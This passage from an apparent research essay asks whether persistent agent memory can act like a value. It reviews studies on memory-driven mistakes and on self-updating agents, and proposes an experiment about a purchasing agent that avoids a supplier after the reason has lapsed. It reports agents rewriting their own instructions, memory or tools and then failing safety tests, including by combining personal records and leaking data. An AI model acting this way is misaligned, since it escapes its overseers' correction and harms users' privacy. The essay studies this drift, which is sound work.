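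Memory of this kind still differs from one long session because it persists after the task ends, so a conclusion from one job can affect an unrelated one. It is also selective, so the purchasing agent might store only "avoid supplier A" without the reason. If A later raises its workers' pay, an agent that remembers the reason can reconsider, but one that has only the note may keep avoiding A. The note would then work much like a value, since it would guide the agent's choices without depending on the facts that first justified it.

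*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found similar mistakes when it compared office assistants with and without memory. The researchers repeated a fixed set of requests as ordinary notes accumulated, so harder requests couldn't explain an increase in mistakes. Mistakes due to memory became more common as the notes built up. In one case, an assistant used an old postcode it had remembered, even though the current email thread corrected it. The mistakes were mostly leaks and misapplied facts, which are poor evidence of changed values.

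In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), agents based on GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 rewrote their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback. In later safety tests, these agents failed 316 of 720 times, while matching agents that couldn't update themselves never failed. This contrast exaggerates the usual effect, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that only the updated agents would fail. Across all the tests tried in the search, the updated agents failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. Many failures occurred because an agent had made a general rule out of a habit that was useful in one task, such as combining personal records from several sources.

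None of this directly tests whether a new belief changes what an agent pursues. *MicroVerse* (2026) comes closer, with a simulation in which agents have a fixed profile of their initial values and goals and a copy they can edit when they reflect. But seeing both profiles may suggest to an agent that it should change, and an edited profile shows only what the agent writes about its values.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) tested restoring an agent's original self-description while keeping its accumulated memories. On most measures, this removed about 2% of the difference between the agent's answers and its original ones. But almost any change to the context greatly altered the wording of the answers, so the difference may have little to do with goals.

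Choices would be a better measure than wording. Researchers could let the purchasing agent learn about A's home workers in one session, then have it choose suppliers over many later sessions as it adds to its notes. They could then tell it that A now pays these workers well, and check that it believes this. If it still avoided A, they could delete the old notes about A and have it choose again. If it then went back to A, the notes had sustained the preference after the reason for it was gone.
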